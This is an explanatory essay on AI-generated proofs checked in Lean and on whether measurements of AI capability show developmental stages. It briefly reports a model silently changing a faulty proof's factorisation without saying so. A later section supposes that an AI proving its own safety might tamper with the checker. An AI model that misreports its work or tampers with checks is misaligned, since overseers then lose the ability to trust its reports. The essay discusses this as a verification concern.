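> If x is a real number and x is at least −1, then x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0.

In Lean it looks like this:

```
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := sorry
```

The first line names the theorem, declares that x is a real number, and labels the assumption *h*. The second line states the conclusion. The word "sorry" is a placeholder for the proof, and Lean treats the theorem as unproved until someone replaces the word with a proof.

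To prove it, one can rewrite the expression as (x + 1)(x − 1)². The assumption makes the first factor at least zero, and a square is never negative. In Lean, a person or a model writes instructions called tactics, which generate a fully detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The check is the same no matter who wrote the tactics or whether they were a lucky guess. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this spares mathematicians from repeatedly checking their work by hand.

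The example comes from Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. At x = 0 the faulty version gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. The model used the correct factors without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the original argument is still wrong.

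### How the main results of 2026 were produced

Until recently, few mathematicians would have bothered to formalise a long proof in Lean. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, calls the work "excruciatingly tedious". In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a planned multi-year project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude formalised the proof in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so Claude was mostly translating existing mathematics into Lean. Formalising proofs this quickly made it practical to check new ones in Lean soon after a model finds them.

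| Result in 2026 | How the proof first appeared | How people gained confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, May | A proof mathematicians could read | Mathematicians verified it |
| Six-sphere, August | A paper of about 120 pages | Lean, after the paper |
| Navier–Stokes, September | A paper and a Lean proof together | Lean |
| OpenAI's papers, October | 722 papers | Lean for some, readers for others |
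| Riemann hypothesis, November | Lean code only | Lean |

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. An OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than he thought possible, using methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in such problems rarely used. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, and that another mathematician, Will Sawin, later found a better one, which shows that people could learn from the model's argument.

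In August an internal Claude model showed that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, roughly meaning that one can cover it with overlapping maps in complex-number coordinates that fit together smoothly. Mathematicians had wondered about this for some 80 years. Claude wrote the paper and then translated the whole proof into Lean. Mathematicians probably accepted such a long paper largely because of the Lean version.

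The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the famous question was whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and TechSpot adds that researchers passed useful ideas between groups of agents. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the model as an internal one more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and reports questions about whether unpublished work by outside mathematicians contributed.

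According to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the agents reached their solution after about 88 hours and 2.7 million messages. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying it in Lean. TechSpot says the agents also used Lean, so they may have tested parts of the argument along the way. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean also played a major role in the competing work of Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge.

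Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper with the Lean code and found that they don't contain the same proof. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5. In another place, both the estimate and the argument for it are different. They argue that the Lean check establishes the theorem but that the paper still has to be refereed like any other, though they don't claim that it is wrong.

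OpenAI's release of 6 October was much less orderly. He counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, ranging from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong, and says OpenAI did not formalise everything or check all the papers. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a Quanta report that most of the results came from a single prompt. Five weeks later, nobody had run the standard tests on many of the formal proofs.

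### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are distributed. Gomes and Kontorovich, in *Riemann Hypothesis in Lean*, state it in a single line, using a close relative of the zeta function called eta:

```
(Re s ∈ (0,1)) ∧ (eta s = 0) → (Re s = 1/2)
```

Here *s* is a complex number and Re *s* is its real part. The line means that if eta is zero at *s* and Re *s* is between 0 and 1, then Re *s* is ½.

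An earlier result on the same subject followed the usual order. In August a Claude model raised the proportion of zeros known to have real part ½ from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. After trying 650 ideas that failed, it coordinated about 60 more agents, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic says Claude wrote up the findings as a paper, which two of the company's mathematicians studied while Claude and another employee produced a version in Lean.

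In November Levent Alpöge, one of those two mathematicians, released a proof of the full hypothesis after months of guiding Claude through repeated attempts. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. This is the best support for the view that formal language is replacing ordinary language. However, Alpöge explained, according to Torres, that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. So Claude had also produced the argument in prose, though it isn't clear whether the prose or the Lean came first.

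In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. They had to establish that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement and not a similar one, and that the proof doesn't depend on a bug in Lean. To check that the code proves the right statement, two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with the one already in Mathlib. To guard against bugs, several checkers written by different programmers examined the proof, since a single bug was unlikely to make them all accept a false proof.

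After these checks, mathematicians still have very little idea why the hypothesis is true. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. So far it derives the hypothesis from thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright.

### Ten unpublished problems

Companies announce their successes and usually don't report failed attempts, so a list of famous results is weak evidence of how often AI succeeds. The First Proof project is a better test. It uses research problems contributed by mathematicians who have solved them but never posted the solutions online, so the answers cannot have been in any model's training data.

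*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports the results of the second batch, which had ten problems. Four AI systems attempted them using models publicly available on 28 May 2026, and experts refereed the solutions for correctness and exposition. On seven of the ten, at least one system, though not necessarily the same system each time, produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The computing cost was tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

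People judged these solutions by reading them, and a Lean file alone would hardly have done well on exposition. Reading takes a long time, so each batch has only ten problems. FrontierMath can have hundreds because each answer is a single number that a computer can check.

### Formal checking without formal reasoning

Fang and colleagues were right that formal checking would become important. They worried that one small mistake could spoil a long chain of reasoning, and Lean solves that problem for any argument someone manages to translate into it. Formal checking is still not universal, as the October papers show, but because of it mathematicians now accept proofs they could never have checked by hand.

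The evidence is much weaker for their prediction that models would reason formally. Most of the systems above are neuro-symbolic, but AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine did the deductions itself, whereas Lean mostly checked what a model had already worked out. There are exceptions. In October 2025, according to Lean's timeline, someone settled one of Erdős's problems with a "vibe-coded" Lean proof, which an AI wrote to their instructions. Companies have also published little of their models' intermediate work, so more of it may have been in Lean than they have shown.

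Program synthesis has done better in some areas. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve writes and improves programs that search for good mathematical constructions, and He credits it with progress on 23 of 67 problems. This works when a computer can score each attempt, such as packing as many shapes as possible into a box. He also notes that language models now routinely use Python and other mathematical software for calculations. They combine code with reasoning in ordinary language, much as mathematicians do when they use computers.

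A defender of the calculus stage could reply that formal logic now shapes the reasoning itself, because developers use Lean to decide which attempts to reward in training, and that this is one of the main reasons for the recent progress. The influence is real, but it produces a model that is better at reasoning in prose.

The comparison with calculus also suggests that a formal language should make hard problems shorter, as Newton's and Leibniz's notation did. At fifty lines to a page, the 17 million lines of Lean would fill 340,000 pages, so the formal version was no shorter than the written one. Others have already begun checking a shortened version. Lean made it possible to check the argument mechanically, but it hasn't yet made the problem easier for mathematicians to think about.

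### Tao and the crisis in foundations

Tao compares the present with the crisis in the foundations of mathematics from about 1900 to 1930, rather than with the calculus of Newton's time. Mathematicians had long worked with sets without saying precisely what a set was. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Such a set would be a member of itself only if it were not, so the assumptions that allowed it, including those behind Frege's logic, led to a contradiction.

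Mathematicians responded by writing explicit axioms that rule out Russell's set. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no such system can prove everything true about arithmetic, or even its own consistency, but no one has found a contradiction in the axioms in a century of use. Explicit axioms also made it possible for a program to check a proof, so Lean is partly a product of that crisis.

In Tao's view, AI tests the values and practices of mathematicians rather than these axioms. Those values and practices include what mathematicians count as a contribution, what they reward and when they say they have understood something. They could leave these matters vague because their goals usually went together. Someone who solved a hard problem would normally also invent a technique, train students in it and give other people something to build on, so the number of solved problems was a good measure of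 progress. A company that tries to solve as many problems as possible can now raise that number without doing much for the other goals.

Tao describes this as a change from scarce proofs to abundant ones. After someone finds a proof, others have to verify it, explain it clearly, absorb it into their own work and eventually put it into textbooks. AI has accelerated the first two steps most, so proofs pile up before the later ones. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranks three results from the same day from most to least "digested": a readable paper on fluids without friction, a rougher paper on fluids with friction, and the Riemann proof.

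Skipping those steps may do harm that isn't obvious at first. Five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) pointed out on Mastodon that a solution would make little difference to weather forecasting. He saw the problem as valuable mainly because people were likely to develop new methods while working on it, and an AI solution could ruin it for that purpose. In the congress essay, he argues that even polished writing can do some harm. When a human author makes an apologetic remark or includes an unusually careful lemma, readers can tell that they have reached the hard part, whereas AI tends to make every step look equally easy.

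Tao proposes that authors shouldn't publish a result if they can't give a clear expert talk on it, and that mathematicians should regard a proof nobody can explain as incomplete, even if Lean has accepted it.

He welcomes the shift of trust from referees to Lean, partly because the best journals have published papers that are wrong. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, draw a different distinction, between knowing a result and understanding it. They argue that when the Lean community certified the Riemann proof, mathematicians gained good public grounds for accepting the theorem, but still had to explain why the argument works. On their account, the October papers may also add a great deal of knowledge, provided people verify and correct them. They don't think mathematicians need to remain indispensable to progress, and they defend human mathematics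 mainly as something worth passing on to later generations.

Mathematicians had already encountered a proof that nobody could survey. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, recalls the 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which used a computer to check more cases than anyone could read. It established the theorem without explaining much about why it holds. But this was only one theorem, and mathematicians had plenty of time to argue about it. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. It might, if the aim is only to know which statements are true.

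I think Tao goes too far in calling a proof "incomplete", since a Lean proof leaves out no steps, but he is right that the work isn't finished.

The situation in early calculus was nearly the opposite. Other mathematicians could see and use the idea behind Euler's method for summing 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, even though the method lacked a justification. The Riemann proof is fully justified, but mathematicians can't yet say what most of its ideas are. The missing-theory claim is therefore a poor fit for the proofs AI produces, even if it fits the training of AI rather well.

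### Why a checked theorem does not make an AI system safe

The last of Fang and colleagues' stages requires people to prove that AI systems are safe. This is further off than success in mathematics suggests. Jiang and colleagues stress that a proof assistant shows that a formal statement follows from its axioms, but not that the statement captures what people meant.

Mathematicians had agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis meant long before anybody proved it. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal statement of it that was in Mathlib before the proof. Mathematicians could therefore compare Alpöge's theorem with a statement that experts had already examined, but no such statement exists for the claim that an AI system is safe.

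Suppose a company wants to prove that its email agent never deceives anyone. It might define deception as sending a sentence that contradicts the company's records, and then prove that the agent never does this. Lean could accept the proof even if the agent misled customers by omitting an important fact or repeating a mistake in the records. A better definition would account for what the customer is likely to believe after reading the message, but that would require a formal model of customers. A mistake in that model would undermine the guarantee even if the proof was valid.

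Narrower guarantees are possible. The company could put a short program between the agent and the mail server that blocks any message to an address outside an approved list. Proving that this program works would require no knowledge of the network behind it. The guarantee would cover only where messages go, and only if the agent had no other way to send them. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof come with a stronger guarantee, a formal proof that they can't accept an invalid proof. That was feasible because logicians have an exact definition of a valid proof.

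Proofs about a real system also depend on assumptions about its environment. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires, but they had to assume that the hardware worked correctly. An AI agent deals with people, websites and other agents, and true assumptions about those would be much harder to state.

AI's progress in mathematics removes one obstacle. A useful theorem about a network with billions of adjustable numbers might need an enormous proof, and AI can now write enormous proofs. It can also suggest definitions, but somebody still has to judge whether they match what people want. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in translating ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language. People can still agree on how to formalize particular statements, as they did for the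 Riemann hypothesis. Agreement will probably be harder for human values, because people disagree about the values themselves as well as how to word them.

If an AI system wrote a proof of its own safety, people would also have to consider that it might have tampered with the check. The Lean community guarded against tampering when it checked the Riemann proof by using an exported copy that any malicious code in the original files couldn't affect. This protects the check, but people relying on a safety proof would still need to write the safety statement themselves, or at least understand it well enough to notice what it left out.

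## Whether measurements of AI capability show stages

A supporter of the five-stage model could reply that mathematics is only one subject, and that AI happened to develop in an unusual order there. But researchers have also measured AI's abilities on many other tasks, in one case back to 2019. If AI developed in stages, these measurements should show signs of them. So far, the pace of improvement has changed at different times in different measurements, and none of the changes clearly marks a new way of representing problems.

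### What a stage model has to predict

AI can pass an exam or prove a famous theorem for the first time while improving at a constant rate, just as a child who grows steadily will one day reach the top shelf. These firsts don't show that AI has entered a new stage, so a stage model has to make predictions that differ from those of steady growth.

| | If AI develops in stages | If AI improves steadily |
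|---|---|---|
| Naming boundaries | Supporters can name the next one before it arrives | People choose boundaries afterwards |
| What happens at a boundary | Progress changes speed, or systems start to work differently | Nothing in particular |
| Other tasks and developers | The same boundary appears, in the same order | Milestones fall in different places |
| Removing an earlier ability | The later ability fails | The later ability suffers no more than others do |
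| Forecasts | Knowing the stages improves them | A smooth trend does just as well |

A boundary between stages can fall on different dates in different places. Writing reached Greece long before it reached Japan, and one AI company may adopt a method a year after another. But the change should appear in more than one kind of task. Otherwise, it may only reflect what developers were training their models to do that year.

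Removing an earlier ability is the most direct test of the recapitulation claim, because each stage is supposed to depend on the one before. A change in speed is weaker evidence, since a company can produce one by buying more chips.

### How scoring can produce a jump

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. If mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is the accuracy per step raised to the 20th power.

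| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Tasks with all 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 98% |

The model may have gradually made fewer mistakes without learning any new method, even though the last column alone shows a nearly useless model becoming a dependable one.

This effect is central to a dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), led by Jason Wei, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply from that size. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted this improvement.

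Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps resulted from how the answers were scored. If answers must match exactly, a model that gives 9,715 for 347 × 28 gets no credit, although only one digit is wrong. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps in a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. By choosing a strict enough score, they could also make image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

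The two groups disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Wei's group had already warned that scoring answers by exact match could hide gradual progress, and Schaeffer's group didn't claim that sudden abilities were impossible.

Later research found some thresholds that better scoring doesn't remove. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of several sizes and tested them repeatedly during training. On some tests, including school mathematics, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell below about 2.2. The threshold remained even when scoring gave partial credit. Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed another explanation for jumps in ability after training small networks many times from different random starting points. At a given size, some networks learned a task and others didn't,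 and the share that learned it rose gradually with size. A company that trains only one model of each size would see this as a jump.

The way tests are scored explains many sudden gains in measured ability, but not all. A jump in a pass rate can matter a great deal to users, because a program that is almost right may not run. But the jump alone doesn't show that the model has begun to work in a new way.

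### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known long-run series. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, which measures an AI agent by how long its tasks take people. METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve like this one to the results:

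```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)
```

Here t is the time a person needs, and β determines how quickly the agent's success falls off on longer tasks. The horizon, h, is the value of t at which the agent has a one in two chance of success. If β is 1, the agent has a one in three chance on a task twice as long as its horizon and a one in five chance on a task four times as long.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. An agent with that horizon may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

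| Model | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3, April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

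Most of these figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The horizon doubled every 196 days on a trend fitted from 2019, every 131 days on one from 2023 and every 89 days on one from 2024. Growth appears to have accelerated, but how much depends on the tasks. With the old set, the doubling time from 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered one estimate for GPT-4 by 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

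Other choices matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for the uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less robust; counting people's failed attempts, for instance, raised them by 28% to 47%.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the steady doubling comes almost automatically from the curve METR fits, since each extra long task that a model solves multiplies its horizon. The curve does multiply the horizon in this way, but METR fits it without using models' release dates. If new models had stopped solving longer tasks, the horizon would have stopped rising whatever curve METR used.

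A more serious difficulty is that equal steps in human time aren't equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 26 AI systems without assuming that equal steps are equally hard, and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

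This may account for part of the apparent acceleration, because leading models crossed that easy stretch in 2024. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes. The horizon doubled roughly every two and a half months between GPT-4o and o3, then about every five months between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. It then more than doubled in under three months with Claude Opus 4.6, but that estimate is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion, since the bottom of its range is 5.3 hours, the same as METR's estimate for Opus 4.5.

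In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January 2026 that the longest horizon in the series would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra had raised the figure in case progress had sped up. By early March, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. This counts against the long-run trend, but a steeper smooth curve would explain the faster progress as well as a new stage would.

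By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. Only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human completion times. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

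The steady trend also appears outside METR's own tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends, though the time horizons differed greatly between areas. A boundary shared across areas would have been much better evidence for stages than a shared trend.

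### The break of 2024

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index needs a way to compare models that took different tests. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), for example, a separate index for mathematics uses a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and it estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

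```
chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))
```

The number *a* measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit above that has a 73% chance. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. These units depend on the formula, so a straight line on this scale could be a curve on another.

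Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the capabilities index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. The arrival of reasoning models is the obvious explanation, although OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the index. The estimated date of a break could easily be wrong by several months, because there are so few record-setting models to fit.

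To test this explanation, Epoch AI compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each curve to the earlier results, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, and repeated this as it added more data. On three of the four measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

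This is the best evidence for a stage in any of these series, because knowing a model's kind helped to predict its score. However, several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures. A forecaster in June 2024, when the test on the index begins, also had no reasoning models to fit a second line to. Epoch AI divided the models this way after everyone knew the division was important.

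The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth was WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. There a single straight line predicted best. *WeirdML Time Horizons* similarly fits one exponential trend, doubling about every five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. (Epoch AI warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break.)

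AI developers also did not all speed up at the same time. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist separates the index by company and finds that the 2024 break came largely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept to their old trend until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. The two companies may have reached the same stage at different times, as two societies might adopt writing centuries apart, but the pattern fits equally well with a useful training technique that one company developed first.

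### The break of 2026 in OpenAI's loss

Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict text in a stage called pretraining. Its pretraining loss depends on the probability it gave to each token that came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of one quarter, the loss would be −ln(¼), or about 1.39. People often state this loss as a perplexity, which here is 4 because the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

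*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this measure for OpenAI's models and proposes it as a shared yardstick for the industry. It argues that developers' many techniques mostly make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it.

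The exact ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since put it at between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a worry that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o, though, so it can't explain a break two years later. Mowshowitz also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

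The two breaks don't coincide, even within one company. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which include the whole period when reasoning models sharply raised the company's test scores. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching break.

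| Break | Where it appears | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI's index, METR's time horizons, the mathematics index | WeirdML, OpenAI's loss, Anthropic's models on Epoch AI's index |
| Late 2025 | Anthropic's models on Epoch AI's index | OpenAI's loss |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI's loss, and less clearly Anthropic's | Epoch AI's index, METR's capability index |

METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many tokens to solve a problem. Pretraining loss measures only the first, while the capability indices let models write as much as they need. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses what models learn from it.

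If that is right, AI has at least two kinds of progress that can speed up separately, so a single sequence of stages would have to treat only one of them as real progress.

### New representations or more resources

The case for a change in kind is stronger for the 2024 break. Models had produced chains of thought before, but reinforcement learning taught them to use the written steps far more effectively. However, Epoch AI notes that developers changed several things within a few months, including how much computing power a model uses to answer and how much of its training consists of reinforcement learning. A trend line can't separate the effects of these changes. The new models also still wrote mostly in ordinary language, so they were making better use of a representation they already had rather than adopting the new formal medium that Fang and colleagues expect.

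A more ordinary explanation may be enough to account for the 2026 break. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved its problems, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power it already had. OpenAI's president had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition, and the date fits the break well. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely true, only that any other should have to explain the break better.

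In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han took one published method for building and training models and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained models on combinations of them. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. This counts against the idea that new designs drove most of the progress in those years. But Patel and Han used less than a millionth of the computing power that went into GPT-4, and they couldn't measure the effect of the transformer because it was introduced before 2019.

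Research effort is harder to assess. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on tests had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and thought AI's help with research had probably caused much of the speedup. Nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic was benefiting from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. Outsiders can't easily choose between these explanations. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers' own estimates of how much AI increases their productivity range from about two to four times, and METR (2026) notes that the reports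 behind these estimates urge great caution.

None of these explanations requires a new way of representing problems, but the companies publish so little about their methods that outsiders cannot rule out a new representation.

### Abrupt changes inside a training run

Researchers have found much clearer stages by looking inside a single network as it trains. The best-known case is the induction head, a circuit that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions an invented lake called Brimble Tarn, and the word "Brimble" later appears again. The model can't have memorised the name, but it can find the earlier "Brimble" and predict that "Tarn" comes next.

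A transformer needs two attention heads in different layers to do this. A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer. The first head attends to the previous token, so it marks the earlier "Tarn" as coming after "Brimble". The second head, called the induction head, relies on that mark. Starting from the current "Brimble", it searches for a token marked as coming after "Brimble" and copies that token, "Tarn", into the prediction.

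*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) found that induction heads form during a short period early in training. In the same period, models abruptly get better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss curve has a visible bump. One-layer models can't form these heads in the usual way, and they showed no such improvement. When the researchers altered the design so that one-layer models could form them, those models showed the improvement too. Switching off the heads in small trained models removed much of the models' ability to use earlier text. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads and the improvement appeared together.

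Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, looked for such periods without deciding in advance what the network would learn. They estimated how freely the network's parameters could vary without making its predictions worse, and divided training at the points where this estimate changed direction. A small two-layer language model first learned which tokens often follow each other, then learned longer common phrases, then formed heads that attend to the previous token, and finally formed induction heads. The last two steps fit the definition of stages well, because induction heads use the output of the previous-token heads.

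Angelica Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how models learn grammar in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They trained models to fill in missing words. Over a brief period, some attention heads began to follow grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. The loss dropped steeply, and the models soon did much better on tests of grammar. When the researchers suppressed this pattern of attention throughout training, the models did worse on those tests, so the later ability depended on the earlier structure. But suppressing the pattern briefly and then letting it develop produced better models than not suppressing it at all, so it did not need to form as early as it usually does.

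Some abrupt changes also have gradual causes. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on addition that wraps round, as hours do on a clock. It memorised the examples, did badly on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly got them right. The researchers examined the numbers inside the network and found that a general method had been growing steadily before the scores changed. The sudden improvement came later, as the network lost its memorised answers.

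### From one network to the whole field

These stages are real, but every network goes through them again. A transformer from 2019 and one from 2026 both start with random weights and probably both form induction heads early in training. The history of AI is about what changed between the two, and a stage they share can't explain that. Ernst Haeckel made a similar mistake about embryos in the nineteenth century, when he claimed that a developing animal passes through the adult forms of its ancestors. Later biologists found that development doesn't preserve evolutionary history in that way.

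The order in which a network learns patterns also depends heavily on its training text. A model learns common word pairs early because they are simple and appear constantly, not because people discovered them first. A model trained mostly on formal proofs might learn in a very different order.

Many small stages can add up to smooth progress. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) suggests that a network learns many separate skills, each rather abruptly, starting with those that help most often. The total loss falls smoothly because the network learns the skills at different times, much as a city's population can grow smoothly although each birth is sudden. Abrupt changes inside models are therefore compatible with a smooth curve for the whole field, and they don't imply that the field has epochs.

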